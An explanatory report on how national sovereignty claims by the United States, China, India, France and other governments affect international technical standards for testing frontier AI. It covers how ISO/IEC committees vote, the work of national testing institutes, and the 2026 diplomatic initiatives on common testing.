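# National sovereignty and international technical standards for testing frontier AI

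## What a testing standard contains and who writes it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, most in the United States and China. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper on who should write standards for such systems, uses a narrower definition that also requires the potential for dangerous capabilities. That potential is the main reason for testing. Governments and companies want to know, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon.

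An international technical standard for testing frontier AI would be an agreement between countries on how to run the tests, so that a result from London would mean the same thing in Washington or Beijing. Governments increasingly object to parts of this idea. A sovereignty claim is a government's assertion that a decision about AI belongs to the nation and that no outside body may make or constrain it. Whether such claims would stop countries from agreeing on a standard, or leave them with a weak one, depends a good deal on which decision the government wants to keep.

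### What makes something a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies whose members represent countries. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, uses their definition of a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. This definition does not make standards compulsory, and a standard binds a company only when a law cites it or a contract requires it.

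A testing standard needs a test method, which covers the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools allowed, the scoring and the reporting. It may also contain a safety threshold, the measured result at which a developer must restrict, safeguard or withhold a model. Many AI standards have little to do with testing. Some define vocabulary, and others, such as ISO/IEC 42001, describe how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can meet a management standard without showing anyone how its models perform. According to the 2024 paper, standards bodies had worked mainly on vocabulary and had begun work on management, but still had much to do on measurement and testing.

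### One standard in five steps

Suppose a group of countries wants a common test of whether a model can break into a company's network without human help. The figures in this example are invented.

The countries first have to agree on the method. Their draft calls for fifty simulated networks, ten attempts at each, a fixed list of hacking tools and a cap on computing costs. The model succeeds if it retrieves a file the testers planted. These details can decide the result. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into any given network on a single attempt. A tester who allows one attempt per network will record a success rate of about 5 percent. A tester who allows ten independent attempts, and counts a network as breached if any of them works, will record 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. At this step a state can vote against the draft, decline to send experts, or keep its best test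 tasks secret on grounds of national security.

If the draft sets a threshold requiring restrictions on any model that breaches 30 percent of the networks, the model above is safe to release under the first way of counting and subject to restrictions under the second. A threshold therefore means nothing until the method is fixed. But countries can agree on how to measure and still disagree about how much risk to accept. A state can refuse the common threshold, choose its own, or deny that any test score should trigger a legal duty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold, but concedes that interpreting such standards will always take some judgment.

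The third step is adoption, when a government writes the method and the threshold into its own rules. It can cite the standard in a law or require it of any company that sells to the state. It can also keep the standard voluntary, adopt only part of it, or exempt whole classes of models. Doing nothing is an effective way to refuse a safety standard, because such standards spread poorly on their own. Roberts and Ziosi contrast them with the standard for railway track width, which companies follow unprompted because their trains cannot otherwise run on other companies' lines. A safety standard mostly protects outsiders, so companies usually need pressure from the law, their customers or their reputation to adopt it. The 50 standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described low take-up of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as something of an exception.

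Testers then need access to the model. For a cyber test, they may need a version without safeguards, because the public version's safeguards block many hacking requests and so hide what the model could otherwise do. A state can forbid its developers to give foreigners access to that version, or decline to require them to give anyone access. In the United States, access depends on voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for government testing before and after release.

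Finally, other countries have to accept the result. Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a product meets a standard, including who tests it and who certifies the outcome. Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept one another's results or certificates without repeating the tests. A state that refuses to accept a result can insist on a second test in its own laboratory, or recognise certificates only from testers it has approved. The developer may then have to hand the model to a new set of testers in every market.

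### The committees and how they vote

The principal international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, formed in 2017 as a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat and Wael Diab, an American, as its chair until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists a Chinese convener for one of SC 42's working groups and includes the testing of AI systems among the committee's subjects. It also gives SC 42's membership in August 2024 as 39 participating members and 26 observers. Despite political hostility, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were all on the list of participating members for the parent committee's plenary in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

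The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) set out the voting procedure. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five of them must also nominate experts. The experts write the draft in a personal capacity, without instructions to represent their countries. The committee then comments on successive drafts until its chair judges that there is consensus, which the Directives define as the absence of sustained opposition by any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must hear sustained opposition, but opponents have no right of veto.

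After that the draft goes to all the national bodies for a twelve-week vote and, in most cases where it has changed, for a final vote of six weeks. It passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A country that voted no only because it regards AI safety as a matter for its own parliament would also have to give a technical reason, or risk its vote not being counted.

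If all 39 participating members voted, and nobody else did, it would take ten negative votes to defeat a draft. A single government therefore cannot stop a standard by itself, though it can look for allies. A rejected draft can also pass later. According to Quality Digest, national bodies rejected ISO/IEC DIS 29500, a file format for office documents, in September 2007. After a meeting to deal with their comments, they had 30 days to change their votes, and the draft passed with 75 percent of participating members in favour and 14 percent of all votes against.

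A standard that wins such a vote is published, but ISO and IEC have no power to make anyone use it, and a country that voted for it may leave it out of its laws. The process is also slow. Under the default periods in the Directives, the ballots and consultations take 38 weeks, not including drafting, and the 2024 paper gives five years as the usual interval between revisions. A cyber test written for one generation of models could be too easy for the next by the time it was published. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026) gave 5 October 2026 as the date when a single set of rules for both organisations would take effect, which simplifies the procedure but does little to reduce the delay.

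Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards that can carry more legal weight. If a product meets a standard that the European Commission requested, the law presumes that it complies with the matching requirements. CEN and CENELEC are preparing such standards for the EU's AI Act. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose AI standards mostly concern the use of AI in communication networks. The 2024 paper describes the ITU as a less promising place to develop frontier standards than ISO and IEC. It cites complaints about lax procedures and politically motivated proposals, as well as the departure of several important participants, including some large American companies.

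### The national institutes

Much of the practical knowledge of how to test frontier models is in government institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. They work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has published guidance on evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Neither institute has direct power to regulate.

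The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interpreted as a turn away from "safety". In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the new term covers the same technologies as the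 existing legal definition of AI. In official American documents, therefore, "super intelligence" does not mean a machine that surpasses human beings.

CAISSI's mandate combines testing with the defence of national interests. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The institute must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". These instructions give it reason to help write international standards and to resist any that would bind American companies from outside. Its own position is also unsettled, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed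 a report on 12 October 2026 that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House.

### Who should write a frontier standard

In an early answer to this question, the 2024 paper set out three groups that could write a standard and rated each for responsiveness (how quickly the group could write and revise one), legitimacy (how widely others would trust the group) and technical expertise. The ratings are the paper's judgments and are not based on measurements.

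| Who writes the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Work that suits the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared testing practices |
| The United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary, interoperability |

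The Seoul Declaration came out of an international AI summit in May 2024. Its original signatories were the European Union and ten countries, including the United States. The paper proposes that this group set the thresholds, because a threshold reflects how much risk a country will accept, and allies are more likely to agree on that. It predicts that China would resist, having had no say, and suggests that the group could later submit its standards to SC 42 to make them international. The three arrangements could also operate at the same time.

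The plan's weak point is that it assumes the signatories think alike. CAISI is meant to guard American companies against regulation by foreign governments, which may well include other signatories, as NIST makes no exception for allies on its page. The paper also acknowledged that most of the institutes would need wider mandates and more staff before they could write standards.

Roberts and Ziosi instead divide the work by how settled the subject is. They would have ISO, IEC and the ITU deal with well-established questions and leave fast-moving technical specifications to newer, quicker institutions, with formal partnerships between the two groups. Their evidence comes from standards on fairness in language models, where people disagree about what fairness is. It applies only partly to a cyber test, because whether a model has retrieved a planted file is a factual question. Their point about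 speed does apply, and it favours having SC 42 publish the general requirements for a sound test and the institutes keep the tasks up to date.

### When a standard counts as blocked or weakened

A testing standard counts as blocked if countries fail to agree on a text, or if a state that hosts leading developers stays outside it. A draft could therefore pass in SC 42 by a wide margin and still be blocked, because approval by forty countries is of little use if the United States or China keeps its own developers out.

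A standard that countries have agreed on is weakened if its text is vague, if it has many opt-outs, or if it yields results that others cannot compare or will not accept. For example, if the text of the imagined cyber test required only a "suitable" number of attempts, two honest testers could report 5 percent and 40 percent for the same model. An exemption for any model that a government considers important to national security could cover nearly every frontier model. If each importing country insisted on repeating the test, the certificate would be of little use outside the country that issued it. Setting a national threshold does not by itself weaken the standard, even if it exposes people to more risk than a neighbouring country would accept, because governments that run the common test still produce comparable results.

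## What governments have claimed and what they have refused

A government that calls AI a sovereign matter may be protecting any of several things, and only some of them have to do with testing. In 2025 and 2026 governments and their critics objected to:

- a global institution with authority over AI, such as a new UN agency;
- binding international rules;
- foreign thresholds, where another country or an outside body decides how much risk is too much;
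- outside access, where foreign testers examine a country's models;
- dependence on models that other countries build and control.

Some of these objections weaken a testing standard more than others. A country can stay out of a UN agency and still test its models the same way other countries do. A country that refuses outside access can also use the common method, but other governments then have to take its results on trust.

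### Washington's case against global governance

The United States declined to sign even a very general statement about AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Sixty-one countries, including China and India, agreed there that AI should be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, reliable and safe. Britain did not sign either, as tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą* reported, and US Vice President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to criticise excessive regulation.

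The State Department made a fuller argument on 25 June 2026, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology and supply chains. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau urged his audience to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in organisations like the United Nations, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also named the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China promotes. Landau objected to institutions and did not mention ISO or IEC, where American experts still help write AI standards.

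At the same summit Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, introduced the phrase "innovation sovereignty". He contrasted it with "digital sovereignty", by which he meant the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its technology. For Helberg, a country is sovereign if it can contribute to the next breakthroughs, with its companies free to invest and its trusted partners free to specialise. This is mainly a claim about industrial policy, and it suits a country that wants to sell its technology abroad. Helberg also said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", which leaves room for some restriction.

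At least one of America's partners, Australia, sees no conflict between this programme and common testing. It has signed the Pax Silica declaration, according to *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026), and its prime minister endorsed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing described below.

President Trump made the broadest American statement on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Daily Sabah quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". On a narrow reading, he opposed binding rules imposed from outside, not voluntary test methods. But "anything to control" is loose enough that an official who wanted to refuse a standard could easily cite it.

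Trump's other remarks that week support the narrow reading. He seems to object more to who makes the rules than to having rules at all. In the same speech he said AI had "some bad elements" that leaders had to manage carefully. He also told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety regulation and would work on it together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

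The administration gives several reasons, and they don't all apply to the same things. Trump's usual reason is the race with China. After the September summit with Xi, he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This is a reason to refuse outside access, because a foreign tester might learn something that helps a rival catch up, and to refuse a foreign threshold, which could delay an American release. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a shared testing method. American developers already submit models to government testing before release, and it would take them little extra time if the testers counted attempts in the same way as their counterparts in London.

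The second reason is that regulation stifles innovation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump repeated this warning in Shenzhen. This objection, too, concerns rules and thresholds. A third reason, unnecessary bureaucracy, came up when France proposed something much closer to a testing standard.

### The French proposal to the G7

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and wanted its members to set up a high-level working group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for digital technologies, sought commitments at two ministerial meetings, in September and October. She later told the French Senate that the United States would not join the other six countries in a statement and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. UA.News' *US did not support France’s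 initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) relayed her account from Politico Europe.

After technology ministers met online on 20 October, France published a summary in its own name. According to the summary, ministers had considered closer coordination on risks, sharing incident data and a separate high-level group. The summary did not commit any of the seven governments, since they had not approved it as a joint text.

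The proposal contained little of what Landau and Trump had attacked. Le Hénanff described a group of seven allied governments that would run tests and exchange information, with no power to make rules. The US government still refused, so its resistance in practice goes further than its speeches about the UN and globalist regulation would suggest.

The administration gave practical reasons, however. An unnamed White House official told Politico Europe that the French framework was vaguely defined and that the administration worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. Neither complaint is a claim of sovereignty. If these were the real reasons, a proposal with a fixed list of tests and a small secretariat might address both. The available evidence, one disappointed minister's testimony and one anonymous reply, is not enough to tell whether they were. France intended to try again in December.

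The same official said government and industry were already working together through the administration's Super Intelligence Force. The Force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If the assessment that Washington asked its allies to wait for depends on the Force, that assessment may well not be ready when France returns to the subject.

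Meanwhile, the administration has been arranging outside checks at home. Officials met on 3 December with six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The administration therefore accepts that someone outside the company should check the models, but it has so far preferred auditors hired by the companies to a group that includes other governments.

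### Testing in the talks with China

Three weeks after the G7 meeting, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, offered China something similar to what France had wanted. In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, he said the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

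The talks behind this remark began cautiously. Before the September summit in Washington, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York for about eight hours and discussed how their countries might notify each other of AI incidents. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) described the exchanges in standard diplomatic terms, as candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump then lowered expectations, writing that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

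The September summit produced two modest agreements: a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides had adopted the term "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

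Bessent's reference to testing before release was therefore an advance in what an American official was willing to discuss with China. It also fits a narrow view of sovereignty, because two governments can describe their methods to each other without creating an institution, accepting a threshold or giving foreigners access to a model. But exchanging practices falls well short of adopting a common method, since each side could go on testing exactly as before.

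The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not visibly advance the idea of an exchange on testing. China's published account said the two countries should keep AI under human control, and the White House had not released an account when CNA wrote its analysis. The day after the meeting, Bessent called it a major achievement that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He did not mention the exchange on testing in the remarks the newspaper reported.

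Even the military agreement is vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese foreign ministry's account contained no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article noted that the idea was not entirely new, since Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

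Trump and Xi have another chance to talk in December. Trump told Fox News that Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami on the 14th and 15th, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Guo Shan, an analyst at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said that Beijing saw a fight inside the American government and did not know whom to talk to.

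### China's support for the UN

On institutions, China's public position is almost the opposite of the American one. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In the summer of 2026, Xi called for more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and at the White House in September he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). China also signed the 2025 Paris declaration.

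China has also long insisted on sovereignty. Xi has promoted "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, when he said that no state should carry out or support cyber activities that undermine another country's national security. Kurosaki, a professor of international law, interprets the concept as a claim to control what happens on China's own territory. He sees the same kind of claim in China's 2021 Data Security Law, which the government justifies by its right over data within its borders. He also notes that China's actions differ from its words, since analysts widely rate it as one of the most prolific intruders into other countries' networks.

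The two positions are compatible so long as the UN's role remains general. A UN body can issue principles that each government applies at home as it sees fit. A test of a Chinese model by foreign experts would be harder to reconcile with China's position, because outsiders would be examining something the state regards as its own to control. Xi's calls for monitoring and human control do not include an offer to allow such tests. Until China offers or refuses one, we can infer little from its support for oversight about what access it would allow.

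China's absence from the September 2026 call for control of frontier models supports the same conclusion. The text asked UN members to consider a new international institution, which China should have found easier to accept than the United States did. It also asked for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. China may have objected to that access, or to a text it had no part in writing, or it may have preferred to deal with Washington directly.

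The evidence on China's willingness to slow down is mostly indirect. Trump said that China shared his wish to leave the technology where it was, but he had an interest in saying so. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, reached a similar view from a different perspective, describing Beijing as taking the high ground on governance "while conceding nothing on capability". A common test method would not require China to concede anything on capability, though a threshold might.

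### India's reasons for staying out

India joined the Paris declaration in 2025, hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and belongs to Pax Silica. But it has stayed out of WAICO, which The Tribune attributes to mutual distrust between India and China, and was not among the first signatories of the September call.

According to The Tribune, India has consistently argued that governance must not become a way to freeze the capability gap between countries. India therefore objects to thresholds and rules for a different reason than Washington does. American officials worry about losing their lead, while India worries that the leading countries will set limits once they are safely ahead and keep latecomers from catching up.

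The article advised the Indian government to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settled the terms between themselves and presented them to everyone else. This is a columnist's view, not official policy, but it shows how a worry about sovereignty can lead a country to join a standards committee. India has good reason to want a say in the test method, since a test written without India would shape any later threshold.

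India's dependence on foreign technology gives it another reason to want to know how foreign models perform in tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Indian policy as combining domestic models and computing capacity with American chips and cloud services, so India will be using foreign models for some time. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, funds safety frameworks as well as computing power and data.

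### The middle powers' call for common tests

"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is the clearest statement from governments that want international testing. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Other endorsers included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen (Hindustan Times, 2026).

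The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluation by people with sufficient access. They asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation expertise. They also asked UN members "to build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution", according to *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* in The Straits Times. That institution would set standards, enable verification (checking by an outside party that a state or company has done what it reports) and bring governments together when AI systems passed certain capability thresholds.

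Reports disagree on the number of signatories. Hindustan Times counted 22 leaders. The Tribune counted 20 countries and the European Union, which also makes 22 if Finland's president and prime minister are counted separately. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. Hindustan Times and Stanciuc both reported that France, the United States, China and Britain had not signed at the launch, and Stanciuc also listed Japan and India as non-signatories. The text remained open to further endorsements.

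A government's absence from this list is hard to interpret because the text combined most of the things that governments object to. A government that liked the idea of common standards but opposed a new UN institution could not endorse only the standards. Britain, for example, has one of the strongest testing institutes in the world, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It seems unlikely that he stayed away because he opposed testing.

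The signatories were giving up little. CSET puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries. Mandatory testing of frontier models would therefore fall mostly on companies in two countries that did not sign. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore justified the request by arguing that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. His argument is sound, but it doesn't give the signatories a way to get access to American or Chinese models.

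Hindustan Times pointed out that the Call also did not specify which technical thresholds would trigger action and did not create a mandatory testing regime. Governments have argued in 2026 about who should make decisions on AI, but in these exchanges none has yet been presented with a specific foreign threshold to refuse. A dispute over thresholds may be harder to settle than the present one over institutions.

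On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron held an online meeting that produced France's own text, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They also planned a shared risk assessment framework for comparing the safety of different models, and the publication of non-sensitive test results in a uniform format (Arab 48, *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). The Paris call comes closer to a testing standard than the September text, and it does not include the UN institution.

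The United States again did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting the day before he spoke about exchanging testing practices with China. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did sign, committing themselves to allow some independent testing under a text that their own government had declined. The value of that commitment remains uncertain because Google and Meta stayed out and, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed, the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

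At that meeting, Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer exchanges between countries on assessing risk and offered the experience of Japan's own safety institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan took part but was not among the signatories. If Libnanews has summarised her correctly, Takaichi was willing to cooperate on measuring risk but wanted each country to decide how to respond. A testing standard can easily accommodate that position if it keeps the method for measuring risk separate from the threshold for acting on it.

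### Whether a national model means refusing outside tests

Many governments have responded to American and Chinese dominance by trying to build their own AI. Kurosaki defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems without foreign dependence or manipulation. He cites an index by CNAS, an American think tank, that counted nearly 130 such national initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026. If each of these governments saw foreign testers as a threat to its independence, a common standard would be unlikely.

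A government that has spent heavily on a national model may treat it as a strategic asset, and Kurosaki shows that several already talk in these terms. Britain has described its AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets", and the Pax Silica signatories have committed themselves to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are especially sensitive because a developer cannot recall them after a theft and a thief can remove the safeguards. An official with these worries could well hesitate to give a foreign laboratory a version of the model without its safeguards.

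Even the strictest reading of sovereignty law does not require governments to hesitate over international testing of frontier AI. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a foreign state to computer systems on a country's territory is a violation, whether or not it does damage. A test that the host government has agreed to is authorised, so France can hold this view and still be one of the strongest supporters of independent testing.

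French policy in other areas is just as protective. CSET classes France as a country that pursues technological sovereignty, with domestic models from Mistral AI and other developers and a growing data centre industry. In November 2025 Macron asked for sovereignty criteria in the EU's choice of sites for large AI computing centres, and for a European preference in public procurement. Yet he also proposed the G7 testing group and the Paris call. Mistral signed the Paris call, as did Canada and its national developer, Cohere. Singapore, which has funded a family of language models suited to Southeast Asia, endorsed the September call.

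According to CSET, hardly any country aims for complete independence. Governments choose the layers they want to control, such as data, language models or public services, and import the rest. This "partial sovereignty" increases the demand for tests. CSET notes that Chinese companies sell systems that foreign governments can run on their own premises, and gives Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya as examples of where this is possible. A government that buys one controls the building and the data but still depends on a model somebody else trained. Of these five countries, Singapore, the Emirates and Kenya endorsed the call for common standards and independent evaluation.

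A national AI programme does change who a government wants to run the tests. After the G7 refusal, Le Hénanff said that France would continue to promote the idea in Europe through INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation, and Inria, its public research institute for digital science. Japan and Britain offered the services of their own institutes. Governments with this capacity will probably want to use it on imported models, even when another country has already tested them. They would then be disputing whose results count, not whether the models should be tested.

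The United States has the most complete AI industry and has been the most reluctant to join shared arrangements. The countries that depend on it have mostly asked for more testing.

### Positions by government

The table shows each government's position as of early December 2026. Where a government has not stated an objection, the third column gives one inferred from its conduct or reported arguments.

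| Government | Claim | Object of objection | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI needs no global governance, and regulation from outside would stifle it | Global institutions and binding rules; outside access, at least for China | Declined the G7 testing group; signed neither the September call nor the Paris call; agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel with China |
| China | AI must stay under human control, and the UN may have a role in overseeing it | No stated objection to common tests; its claims to territorial control suggest resistance to outside access | Signed the 2025 Paris declaration; did not sign the September call or the Paris call; agreed on the dialogue with the United States |
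| India | Governance must not freeze the gap in capability | Thresholds and rules that others set; dependence on foreign technology | Signed the 2025 Paris declaration; joined Pax Silica; stayed out of WAICO and, at its launch, the September call |
| France | Europe should favour its own suppliers, and frontier models need independent tests | Dependence on foreign technology | Proposed the G7 testing group; launched and signed the Paris call; was not among the first signatories of the September call |
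| Japan | States may monitor models in different ways | Uniform oversight, which would include foreign thresholds | Supported exchanges on risk assessment; attended the Paris meeting without signing |
| Britain | The G20 should reach a global agreement on AI | None stated | Offered its institute's expertise; attended the Paris meeting without signing; was not among the first signatories of the September call |
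| Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway | The risks cross borders and need common standards | None of the five in these texts | Signed both the September call and the Paris call |
| Australia, Germany, Singapore and other signatories of the September call | Companies should have to test models before deployment | None of the five in that text | Endorsed common standards and the study of a UN institution |

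## Agreeing on how to test

The United States refused the French plan for a G7 testing group and signed neither of the two calls for common standards in the autumn of 2026. Yet since November 2024 it has belonged to a group of governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, that writes shared guidance on how to test AI models. The group completed its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026, within weeks of Landau's speech against global governance.

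### The International Network

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. Even an agreement among all ten would leave out China, one of the two countries where most frontier developers work, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed to China would take place outside the Network.

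The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members confirmed the present name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the new name reflects a long-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable methods. The American institute, which hosted the meeting, had already dropped "safety" from its own name. We can only guess whether the members made the change to keep the United States in the group, but a group devoted to measurement is clearly easier for this administration to belong to than one devoted to safety.

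The US government has been open about what it wants from the Network. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST credits its own institute with founding the Network and says the institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promises to go on advocating for US interests there, and notes that the members' early consensus reflects much of the institute's own work. A government with these aims has given up no sovereignty by joining, because it can use the Network to spread its own methods. Its membership is therefore little evidence of whether it would accept a method written mainly by others.

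### Joint tests

The members began testing together almost immediately. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. They tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up things that were not in a text it had been given, and its abilities in several languages.

Singapore led a second, larger exercise in 2025. The institutes tested whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. They gave two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Both language models and people marked the answers, and their marks did not always match. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks.

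The models in the first two exercises had published weights, so any laboratory could download them without asking the developer for access. This makes joint testing much easier, but it also means the exercises did not show whether governments would let each other test their most sensitive models.

Laboratories that test the same weights may still get different results. *Best Practice*, the guide that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, warns that a laboratory running a model on its own computers can lower the score by compressing the model to save memory, setting up the conversation format wrongly or using software with a bug. It also warns that commercial providers can serve the same model with different capabilities. The guide recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large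 discrepancy before continuing.

### The consensus of February 2026

Before they wrote the guide, the members listed eight points on which they agreed. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Evaluators should:

- decide in advance what a test is for;
- publish their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance;
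- check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each test separately in the report;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- include estimates of uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

No government seems likely to object to any of these on grounds of sovereignty. They are also so general that two laboratories could follow all eight and still run quite different tests.

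The questions the members left open are closer to real disputes. They had not settled how flexible a report template should be, which matters a good deal for comparing results between countries. They also had not settled what evaluators should share, since a published test of dangerous abilities may help someone reproduce them. Other open questions were which measurements to prioritize, whether every test needs a theory of how harm would occur, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it.

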